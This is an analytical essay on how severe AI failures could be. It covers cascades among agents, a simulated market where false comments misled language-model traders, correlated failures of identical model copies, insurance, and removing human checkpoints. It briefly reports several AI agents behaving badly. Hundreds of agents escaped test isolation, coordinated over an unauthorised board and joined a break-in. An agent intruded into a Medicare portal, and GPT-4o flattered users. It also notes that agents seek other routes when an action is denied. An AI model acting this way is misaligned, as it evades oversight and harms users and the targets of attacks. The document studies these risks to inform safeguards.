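If the overshoot follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the right-hand side is $e^{-y^{1/k}}$, which is heavy-tailed but not fat-tailed if $k$ is greater than 1. In this version, the loss has a fat tail only if the overshoot does.

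Alternatively, the loss could be greatest immediately past the threshold and shrink further out, as $u^{-k}$. A large loss then requires a very small overshoot:

$$P(Y > y) = P(0 < u < y^{-1/k}) \approx f(a_c)\, y^{-1/k},$$

where $f$ is the probability density of $a$. This is a fat tail with exponent $1/k$, and it needs nothing unusual in the fluctuations of $a$. But it implies that a system that barely crosses the line does more damage than one that goes far beyond it, which seems implausible for computing power or agency.

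Perrier combines elements of both versions. The main theorem assumes that losses become unbounded at the threshold, while the leading example has them grow from zero as the overshoot increases. Perrier also acknowledges that the tail could be exponential or polynomial, depending on how $a$ varies. The paper is more useful as a description of what one would have to measure than as evidence about how severe AI failures are. The branching model is more informative because it produces a power law at $R = 1$ without assuming that any single failure does unlimited damage.

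### Language models in a simulated market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated financial market to study how the errors of many agents combine. The market had a single asset. The researchers set its true value at 100, raised it to 120 a third of the way through and lowered it to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were language-model agents, and the rest bought and sold at random. All the agents in a market ran the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. In every round the agents received the current price and a noisy estimate of the true value. Their orders then moved the price that everyone received in the next round.

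When the agents had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as they replaced more of the random traders. With only agents trading, the average gap was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders for a given mispricing.

In another experiment, every agent also received eight market comments per round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 percent too high. Adding agents now made the market worse. When all the traders were agents, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction was 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet. When the comments were harmless and mixed, the figure was 100 percent for all three models.

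Sonnet is the most capable of the three on general benchmarks, and it did worst with false information. Ross and colleagues used a separate test to explain why better models could make a market riskier. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each response that the gap between price and value could explain, and compared what remained. More capable models were more similar in this remaining behaviour, whether or not they came from the same company.

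Averaging cancels out independent errors but not shared ones. In the test, averaging over any number of models could not bring the variance of the remaining behaviour below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. If this holds elsewhere, buying agents from several companies offers less protection than one might hope.

The evidence for a link with capability is limited. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. The false comments also included instructions to trade on a lower estimate, so better models may have done worse partly because they follow instructions better. Each condition with false comments had only three runs, and the market was artificial.

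The experiment is also only partly about cascades. Agents influenced one another through the price, but the false comments reached all of them directly, and Ross and colleagues place their work closer to failures from a shared cause than to contagion. They measured average gaps, which can't show how fat a tail is. But the same agents made ordinary errors smaller and errors under false information much larger, so a regulator who looked only at ordinary trading days would conclude that the agents had made the market safer.

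### The Flash Crash of 2010

Automated traders caused a cascade on 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. According to two US regulators, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a large investor started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, a type of bet on the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about 4.1 billion dollars, and the investor was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

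The program ignored prices, but its volume target created a feedback loop in which trading among other firms could speed up its selling. Fast trading algorithms bought some of the contracts and could resell them within moments, and every resale added to the volume. If each contract that the program sold changed hands $h$ times within a minute, it added $h$ to the volume and led the program to sell another $0.09h$ in the next minute. The loop's branching ratio was therefore $0.09h$, and it would have reached 1 if contracts changed hands about 11 times. This is only a sketch of one loop, and falling prices created others by setting off automatic sell orders.

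By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. They and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. On this evidence, the crash could have happened without any algorithm malfunctioning, and testing each one separately would probably not have revealed the danger.

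*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* puts the fall at about 1 trillion dollars in 15 minutes. That figure greatly overstates the lasting harm, because the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price by 3:08 p.m. But people who sold near the bottom missed the recovery. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades, many of them for retail customers, went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled some of these trades.

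The Flash Crash shows that automated systems can turn an ordinary decision into a market-wide event faster than people can respond. Drum (2010), writing in Mother Jones, found a single large order a more worrying cause than market manipulation, which regulators can at least try to police. The crash was brief and largely reversible, so it is a better precedent for the speed of a cascade than for catastrophic harm.

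### Pauses, people and missing connections

An automatic circuit breaker helped end the crash. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to return to the market. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but regulators described the same sequence.

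During those five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but they could not trade. The pause stopped the cascade from spreading while letting correction continue. Suspending a group of agents for an hour would achieve much less if nobody used the hour to look for the error, because the agents would resume with the same wrong information. The five-second pause covered only the E-mini, and some individual shares kept falling after it as automatic sell orders met very few buyers.

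Human delay lowers $R$ in a similar way. If an undetected failure causes others at a steady rate of $r$ per hour and someone stops it after an average of $t$ hours, then $R = r \times t$. When a person collects results once a day and passes them on, $r$ is low, and colleagues have hours to notice a mistake. Halving either $r$ or $t$ halves $R$. When $R$ is close to 1, even modest safeguards can make cascades much smaller. Reducing $R$ from 0.9 to 0.45 shrinks the mean cascade from 10 failures to fewer than 2, and the cutoff from about 190 to about 4.

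Another agent can do some of the checking, but perhaps less reliably than its own accuracy suggests. Reid and colleagues warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. Giving an agent outside evidence may work better. When Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to the agents their method had identified as weak points, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points and the amount of text to process rose by 16 percent.

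A company can also leave agents unconnected. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) expect AI systems to pose less severe risks if they operate in closed settings or have few connections to other systems. They worry more about links to infrastructure, where a failure can return to its source. For example, a power cut can take down internet connections that the power network relies on, causing more power cuts. They also recommend early intervention, which fits the branching model because stopping a cascade at its first failure prevents the later ones.

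No documented failure involving several AI agents had caused a catastrophic loss by mid-2026. The break-in at Hugging Face that July involved hundreds of agents, and Reuters reported no damage from it. This record makes an $R$ close to 1 unlikely if cascades are already common and people notice the large ones. Among 10,000 cascades at $R = 0.99$, about 166 would contain more than 1,000 failures, whereas at $R = 0.9$ there is a 91 percent chance that none would.

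The past record also comes from networks in which people still pass on much of what spreads. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* expects networks to become larger, faster and more densely connected as AI agents replace people in them. It adds that researchers have mostly studied the resulting instabilities in small, abstract games with simple AI systems. Faster and denser connections would raise $R$ unless correction improved at the same rate, and larger networks would let one cascade reach more agents.

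## Identical copies that fail together

Copies of the same model can fail together without a failure spreading from one to another, as it does in a cascade, because they have the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's responses. If an unusual date format leads one copy to misread an invoice, it will probably lead every other copy to misread it too.

Copies of one model have the same blind spots, whereas a company's thousand accountants have different training and habits, so some of them will notice what others miss. The copies can also all change overnight. Trout and colleagues note that employees fall for fraudulent emails too, but employees aren't all updated at the same moment.

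In a common-cause event, one fault or trigger makes many copies fail together without the copies influencing one another. The risk is greatest when a single algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain kind, which computer scientists call algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if everybody grows the same crop.

### A million copies at 1,000 dollars each

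Suppose $N$ copies of a model are running, and each fails on a given day with probability $p$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the failures of any two copies. It is 0 if the copies fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days. The average number of failures is $Np$ whatever the correlation, but the variance of the number of failures $F$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = Np(1-p) + N(N-1)\rho\,p(1-p) = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho].$$

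The first term adds up the variances of the individual copies. The second adds up the covariances between them, one for each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of $N$, so in a large fleet the second term outweighs the first even when the correlation is tiny.

If a million copies of a system each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any day, and each failure costs 1,000 dollars, then on average 100 copies fail each day, at a total cost of 100,000 dollars. If the copies fail independently, the standard deviation is 10 failures, so nearly all days have between 70 and 130. A correlation of 0.01 between any two copies' failures raises the standard deviation to about 1,000.

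The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation ten times the mean requires many quiet days and a few terrible ones. In the simplest such pattern, copies fail only on bad days, when a fraction $r$ of them fail together. For the average to stay the same, bad days must occur with probability $p/r$, and the correlation is then

$$\rho = \frac{r-p}{1-p},$$

which is practically equal to $r$ when $p$ is small. A correlation of 0.01 can therefore mean that 1 percent of the copies fail together on one day in 100. The table shows some other possibilities, all with the same average cost of 100,000 dollars a day.

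| How the copies fail | Correlation | How often | Failures on such a day | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | every day | about 100 | about 100,000 |
| 1 percent together | 0.01 | 1 day in 100 | about 10,000 | 10 million |
| 10 percent together | 0.1 | 1 day in 1,000 | about 100,000 | 100 million |
| All together | 1 | 1 day in 10,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |

In the last row, a single trigger makes every copy fail about once in 27 years. Over that period, the worst day for independent copies would have about 140 failures and cost 140,000 dollars. A manager who spent ten years watching the copies with the shared trigger would have a 69 percent chance of seeing no failure.

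Copies with identical weights fail in large numbers on the same day only when something reaches them all at once, such as an update, a leap day, a news story that prompts everybody to ask the same question, or an attacker who sends the same text to every copy. Without a shared trigger, their failures can be independent even though they have the same flaw. Suppose each of a million copies mishandles a certain rare request and receives such a request about once in 10,000 days, at times unrelated to the others. About 100 copies would then fail each day.

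However, the independent failures all come from the same flaw, so they count as one incident. If nobody finds the flaw for 300 days, that incident contains 30,000 failures and costs 30 million dollars, even though no single day looked unusual.

### An outlier instead of a power law

The harm from the incident with the shared trigger is limited to 1,000 dollars times the number of copies, but this limit rises with every copy a company installs.

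Suppose that a fleet has 100 unrelated failures a day as well as the trigger. Over 27 years it would have about a million incidents that cost 1,000 dollars each and one that costs 1 billion, with nothing in between. The single outlier would account for half the total loss, and nobody could predict it by fitting a curve to the other incidents. This is not a fat tail in the sense of a power law, because a power law with an exponent of 1 would produce about a hundred losses above 10 million dollars for every one above 1 billion.

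A power law could still appear across the industry, because different faults affect very different numbers of copies. One fault might lie in a single company's settings and another in a tool that thousands of companies use. If the number of copies that share a fault follows a power law, so will the size of incidents, just as losses could have a fat tail because firm sizes do.

Trout and colleagues list several things that agents share besides their weights. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60 percent of the computing, storage and networking that agents depend on. One flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building agents, could have exposed customer data through every agent built on it. Security researchers, not criminals, found most of the documented flaws of this kind. But with so few companies at the top of the market, there may be too few very large faults for their sizes to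 form a smooth curve, and the worst incidents could be outliers here as well.

### How similar the models are

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people in a simple game. They asked 301 Americans and 16 models to answer 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. The people could earn a one-dollar bonus, while the models were only told about a reward. Each model answered every question 50 times under each set of instructions, with no memory of its other answers.

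The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Two copies that were trying to differ gave the same answer almost twice as often as two people who had no reason to differ. The models' written reasoning shows that they often understood the task and looked for obscure answers, but copies that reason alike tend to settle on the same one. Ballestero and colleagues partly solved the problem by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

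Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11 percent of the time when they were supposed to differ, while two copies of Google's Gemma 3 agreed 93 percent of the time. Models that reason step by step did better at this task than the others, and all 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better still. Two copies naming the same city is also harmless, but thousands of purchasing agents choosing the same "unusual" supplier during a shortage could do harm.

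*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that when two models on one public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether one can tell in advance which models will fail together. They collected the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran the texts through a file-compression program. If two texts have patterns in common, the program can compress them more tightly together than separately. The distance between texts $x$ and $y$ is

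$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}},$$

where $C$ is the length after compression and $xy$ is the two texts joined together. The distance is close to 0 for nearly identical texts and close to 1 for unrelated ones. Tieman and Markou also scrambled the texts and repeated the calculation, which let them remove the part of the distance that came only from how often each character appeared.

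They then gave the same models questions with known answers from ten families of benchmarks, and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer. On their scale, 0 means no more often than chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs with the most similar texts scored 0.167 on average, and the least similar pairs scored 0.086. Similarity in the meaning of two models' texts made almost no difference (0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar).

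After adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning, they found a rank correlation of −0.216 between compression distance and shared errors, with a 95 percent interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative in all ten families of benchmarks, though clearly different from zero in only four. A company could use this method to choose a second model to check its first, and might roughly halve the number of shared errors above what chance would predict. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

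Separately trained models make the same mistakes partly because they learn from the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analysed this mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning* for models that sort cases into two classes. If one case in 1,000 is of a rare kind, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen examples include none is $0.999^n$, which is 37 percent for 1,000 examples and 0.7 percent for 5,000. If the training data contain none, every model trained on them may get these cases wrong. More data would help, but training another ten models on the same data won't. Other mistakes come from chance events during training, and a second training run on the same data can be enough to avoid those. Language models train on far more than 5,000 examples, but some situations are so rare or so new that even very large datasets lack them.

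Developers also train models on the outputs of another model, called the teacher, to copy its skills at low cost. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this process, known as distillation, copies weaknesses too. The researchers searched for slightly altered inputs that make models fail. They measured a group's robustness as the smallest number of these inputs an attacker needs to defeat a given share of the models, divided by the number of models in the group. In a group of 20 models, robustness at 85 percent is 0.05 if one altered input defeats 17 of them, and 0.4 if it takes eight.

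In one experiment, researchers trained 20 varied models for recognising handwritten digits on labels from a single teacher model. Afterwards, an attacker needed substantially fewer altered inputs to defeat 85 percent of the models. Testing each model separately did not reveal this change. Language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or from Anthropic's Claude Opus also had lower estimated robustness as a group than their parent models. These figures depend on how well the researchers searched for attacks, and they assume an attacker who can see inside the models, which outsiders usually can't do with commercial ones. Still, a company that buys models from three developers may find that all three share weaknesses inherited from the same teacher.

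### An update, a break-in and an outage

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, to make it more agreeable. The new version flattered its users and, according to Trout and colleagues, reinforced some users' delusions. OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had done well in most of its tests and that the few people who tried it before release had liked it.

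ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update had seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would be 5,000 people. The actual number is unknown, and for most users the flattery was probably no more than an annoyance. But a change that one company made to one model reached all of these users within days, which no group of badly trained human advisers could have done.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, published reports on it in August. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

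If OpenAI's 1,200 agents had acted independently and broken in as rarely as Anthropic's did (one run in 23,500), they would have produced an average of 0.05 break-ins. The two companies' tests differed too much for an exact comparison, but 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, which can't be a coincidence. The agents had the same kind of task, ran without the usual filters and had the same way out of their test environment, which would tend to make them fail together. They also communicated, so some may have joined because others did. We therefore can't tell how much of the attack had a common cause and how much spread from one agent to another.

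The attack also shows that harm does not always grow in proportion to the number of copies. In the example of the million copies, each failure harmed a different victim. In this attack, 700 agents targeted the same company, so the total damage depended mostly on how much that company had to lose.

The clearest precedent comes from ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. No attacker was involved and no computer infected another, so this was almost purely a common-cause event.

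Trout and colleagues estimate that American losses were in the tens of billions of dollars. That may be too high, since the risk-modelling company Parametrix estimated direct losses of 5.4 billion dollars for the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Either way, large total losses did not require a disastrous loss from any one computer, since an average loss of 1,000 dollars across 8.5 million computers would add up to 8.5 billion dollars.

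### What worries insurers

Insurers rely on their customers' losses being mostly unrelated. They use the term accumulation risk for the danger that one event will cause claims on many policies at once. The variance formula shows why selling more policies doesn't remove this danger. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{SD}(F)}{Np} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}{Np}}.$$

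If the copies fail independently, this ratio shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. With a positive correlation, it never falls below $\sqrt{\rho(1-p)/p}$. In the example with a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation stays at about ten times the mean, whether an insurer covers a million copies or a billion.

An insurer covering the million copies with the shared trigger would need about $36.5 million a year in premiums just to match its average losses. The $1 billion loss would use up 27 years of premiums in a day, and it could come in the first year.

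According to Trout and colleagues, three companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) account for over 80 percent of deployments of the large models that others build products on, so a defect at one of them could affect thousands of policyholders. The figure is uncertain, because Trout and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of deployments and in another as a share of the market, and they say that nobody systematically tracks what percentage of agents rely on the same three providers. Each company also offers several models, so there are fewer exact copies of any one model than its maker's market share suggests.

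Most insurers could not easily work out what such a defect would cost them. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it.

To reduce their accumulation risk, insurers that explicitly cover agents set low limits on what each policy pays, typically in the tens of millions of dollars. Some also exclude losses from large failures at the companies that supply the models. Policy limits don't cap the total loss from a fault that many customers share. If an insurer has sold 500 policies with limits of $10 million each, a fault that affects every customer could cost it $5 billion. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that contracts define which losses count as a single event.

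Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about 50 billion dollars, and almost none above that. Fifty million copies that each caused 1,000 dollars of damage would reach that limit. The limit reflects roughly how much the insurance industry can pay, not how likely such losses are. They put American losses from the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about 150 billion dollars in today's money.

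American law already divides the cost of a nuclear accident in a way that some think could work for AI. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. This arrangement compensates victims, but it reduces the harm only if insurers and governments demand safer systems in return.

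### Whether variety is worth its price

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture does less harm than its critics think. Raghavan also co-wrote a 2021 paper that helped establish the opposing case. Hedden and Raghavan mostly discuss hiring, where critics fear that a candidate rejected by one firm's algorithm will be rejected everywhere. But if all firms rank candidates the same way, the first firm hires the top candidate and the next hires the runner-up. Monoculture doesn't change the number of jobs, so the same number of people go without one.

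This argument works because two firms can't hire the same person. Most of the harm that agents can do has no similar limit, since deleting one company's database does not protect another's. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their argument is weaker where one choice doesn't rule out another, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

They take the loss of information more seriously. Several equally accurate algorithms together provide more information for a decision than one does. In their simulations of hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, firms with independent algorithms hired better people than firms that shared one, but the best results came from combining all the independent estimates into a single shared ranking. Combining models this way should make ordinary mistakes rarer, but everyone would then depend on the same system. If a bad update disabled it, all its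 users would still fail together.

The shared model may also be better than the alternatives. Suppose a million agents could either all use the best model, which fails everywhere on one day in 10,000 at a cost of 1 billion dollars, or be divided equally among five models that are each twice as likely to fail on a given day. With one model, the average loss is 100,000 dollars a day, and a failure occurs about once in 27 years. With five models that fail independently, the average loss doubles to 200,000 dollars a day, but failures typically cost 200 million dollars and occur about once in 2.7 years. An insurer with 500 million dollars in reserve should prefer the five models, while a government that could easily absorb a loss of 1 billion should prefer the single one. The case for variety is weaker if the five models share weaknesses, as the research on shared errors suggests they would.

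Companies also give copies of the same model different instructions, documents and tools, so a request that an airline's agent mishandles may never reach a hospital's. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies agreed less often when each had a different persona to play. These differences help against faults that only certain inputs trigger, but much less against a bad update, which changes the model regardless of a company's instructions.

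Trout and colleagues are also optimistic about backups because, they say, model companies run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most software developers keep another company's model ready to take over. They cite no evidence for how common such backups are. A backup is useful when a model stops responding, because the software can detect the problem and switch, but much less useful when the model keeps responding with bad answers. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, kept responding normally, so it would not have triggered an automatic switch. The backup may also be overloaded if everyone switches at the same time.

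The strongest argument for identical copies is that one correction can repair them all. Retraining a thousand accountants takes months, whereas OpenAI replaced the faulty GPT-4o in about a week. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias is easier to detect when all decisions come from one algorithm, and the same should be true of many other faults. Trout and colleagues point out that replacing models often also prevents old flaws from accumulating for decades, as happened with asbestos and other toxic materials.

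But the channel that delivers a correction to every copy can deliver a fault just as quickly. Developers can reduce this risk by releasing updates in stages. In the example, sending a faulty update to 1 percent of the copies first would limit the loss to 10 million dollars, if the fault showed up before the rest received it. The GPT-4o update might have passed such a trial, because the people who tried it early liked it.

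Correcting a shared flaw at its source doesn't always undo the damage. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in less than an hour and a half, but many of the crashed computers could not download the replacement, and technicians had to repair them by hand. A developer also can't correct copies of its model that are outside its control. People who have downloaded a model, or trained their own on its outputs, keep its flaws until they fix or replace their version.

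## What happens to severity when human checkpoints are removed

A developer can correct a million copies of an AI system within minutes, but only after somebody notices that something is wrong. With agents, that depends on how many checkpoints remain where a person must approve an action or can notice and stop what the agent is doing. Incidents mainly become more frequent when agents can act without prior approval. They last longer when nobody is there to stop them, and if the damage compounds in the meantime, the tail of the severity distribution gets fatter.

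### Several reviewers, one mistake

If $k$ reviewers check every action an agent proposes, any of them can block it, and each independently misses a share $m$ of the harmful ones, then a share $m^k$ of the harmful actions gets through. Three reviewers who each miss 10 percent let through 1 harmful action in 1,000, so a company that removes all three will have a thousand times as many incidents. The tail exponent of the severity distribution stays the same unless the reviewers were better at catching the worst actions.

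Reviewers often fail together, though. Suppose that on nine days in ten each of the three misses 5 percent of harmful actions, and on the tenth day, before a deadline, each misses 55 percent. Each reviewer still misses 10 percent on average, but together they let through

$$0.9 \times 0.05^3 + 0.1 \times 0.55^3 \approx 0.017,$$

or about 1 in 60. That is 17 times as many as the formula predicts, and nearly all of them get through on deadline days.

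Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Researchers call this approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, based on a model rather than tests on people, that more approval requests can reduce safety, because a reviewer who reads five requests carefully may approve the three-hundredth with little scrutiny. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or to show them harmless-looking summaries that exploit automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement.

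Reviewers also share assumptions. Three people who read the same misleading summary will probably all approve the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. An agent might copy a customer list into an empty folder and make that folder public an hour later. Either step could look harmless to any number of reviewers who see only that step.

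Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains figures that allow a rough test of whether people and an automatic classifier, a model that checks the agent's actions, miss dangerous commands independently. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment, where one permission prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). If their misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both. In fact 110 did, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 that the classifier let through. Having these testers review the commands that the classifier allowed would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

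Denying an agent's request may not prevent harm, because agents often look for another way to reach their goal. If the alternatives are just as harmful and the reviewer misses 10 percent of them, the agent has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one through in five attempts.

### Damage that grows until someone stops it

As with alarms and shutdown switches, damage that grows exponentially until someone stops it has a Pareto tail. If it starts at 1 unit and grows at a rate $g$ per hour, and someone discovers and stops it at a constant rate $d$ per hour (after $1/d$ hours on average), then

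$$P(X > x) = x^{-d/g}, \qquad x \ge 1.$$

The tail exponent $\alpha$ is $d/g$. The damage doubles at regular intervals, and the chance that the incident is still running falls by the same factor over each interval.

The result is well known outside AI. Reed and Hughes (2002) used it in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes* to explain why so many quantities follow power laws. A city's size when somebody measures it, for example, depends on how fast the city has grown and how long it has existed.

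If damage doubles every two hours, the growth rate $g$ is about 0.35 per hour. When people stop incidents after one hour on average, the tail exponent $\alpha$ is about 2.9, so the mean and variance of the damage are finite. When they take ten hours on average, $\alpha$ is about 0.29 and the mean is infinite. The mean becomes infinite once the average time to stop an incident reaches about 2.9 hours.

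Damage that grows steadily behaves differently. If an agent overpays suppliers by $v$ dollars an hour, the loss is $v$ times the duration, and

$$P(X > x) = e^{-dx/v}.$$

This is an exponential distribution, which stays thin-tailed however long discovery takes. If discovery takes ten times as long, the average loss is ten times as large. The table compares the two kinds of growth.

| How the damage grows | Average time until someone stops it | Chance of more than 100,000 dollars | Chance of more than 10 million dollars |
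|---|---|---|---|
| By 1,000 dollars an hour | 1 hour | practically zero | practically zero |
| By 1,000 dollars an hour | 10 hours | 1 in 22,000 | practically zero |
| From 1,000 dollars, doubling every two hours | 1 hour | 1 in 590,000 | practically zero |
| From 1,000 dollars, doubling every two hours | 10 hours | 1 in 4 | 1 in 14 |

Real losses can't keep doubling forever, and the mean loss depends on how large they can get. With ten hours to discovery, the mean loss in the last row is about $191,000 if losses can grow to at most $1 million, and about $26 million if they can grow to $1 billion.

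The effect of removing human checkpoints depends on whether damage compounds, as it can when stolen credentials open further systems or malicious software copies itself. Some damage is complete before anyone could react. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too fast for someone monitoring the system to stop it partway, but someone who had to approve the command could have prevented it.

Errors that spread among agents can compound too. Suppose each uncorrected error produces new ones at a rate $b$ per hour, agents and people correct each error at a rate $c$, and someone ends the whole incident at a rate $d$. For this kind of process, Reed and Hughes give a power-law tail with exponent $d/(b-c)$ if $b > c$. If $b = c$, the tail is thinner than any power law but heavier than an exponential, and if $b < c$, it falls exponentially. With $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.6$, severity is therefore thin-tailed.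 If a company then removes the staff who made half the corrections, $c$ falls to 0.3. With an average of ten hours until someone ends the incident ($d = 0.1$), severity now has a power-law tail with exponent 0.5. This can happen even if those staff never stopped a major incident, because their small corrections were keeping the tail thin.

Reed and Hughes also allow growth to fluctuate randomly. If the logarithm of the damage varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 per hour around the same average growth, the exponent for one-hour discovery falls from 2.9 to 2.1. But the mean still becomes infinite when $d$ falls to $g$.

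The assumption of a constant discovery rate matters more, because people usually notice a large loss sooner than a small one. If the rate depends on the damage, the chance of exceeding $x$ becomes

$$P(X > x) = \exp\left(-\int_1^x \frac{d(y)}{g\,y}\,dy\right).$$

If the discovery rate rises in proportion to the damage, so that $d(y) = d_1 y$, the probability that the damage exceeds $x$ is $e^{-(d_1/g)(x-1)}$. Severity is then thin-tailed even though the damage compounds at rate $g$. A runaway cloud-computing bill may work like this, since somebody will query a bill of 10 million dollars faster than one of 1,000 dollars. The discovery rate may not rise this way when a system copies data, because copying a million files can be as hard to notice as copying ten.

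In the known intrusions by agents that were discovered slowly, the damage has so far mostly stopped growing by itself. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal. Damage that doubled every two hours would have doubled more than 600 times by then, so the actual damage did not compound at that rate for most of that time.

### How much checking is left

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the broadest data on human involvement. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 percent looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

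These figures are reassuring about the typical action, but Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures on human involvement as upper bounds. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that makes 500 calls takes four irreversible actions on average. People appeared to be involved in 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent for the most complex ones. Approving every step gets harder as the number of steps grows.

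In Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic concludes that these users have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. If so, they prevent fewer incidents but can still stop one that has started, which matters more for limiting the most severe harm.

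The reasons for the interruptions weaken this argument a little. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Someone who interrupts because the agent is slow may also notice a dangerous action, but the interruption rate doesn't measure that.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Even 45 minutes is well below the 2.9 hours in the example above. The end of a turn gives the user a chance to discover damage, but a user who sees a report of success may not look further.

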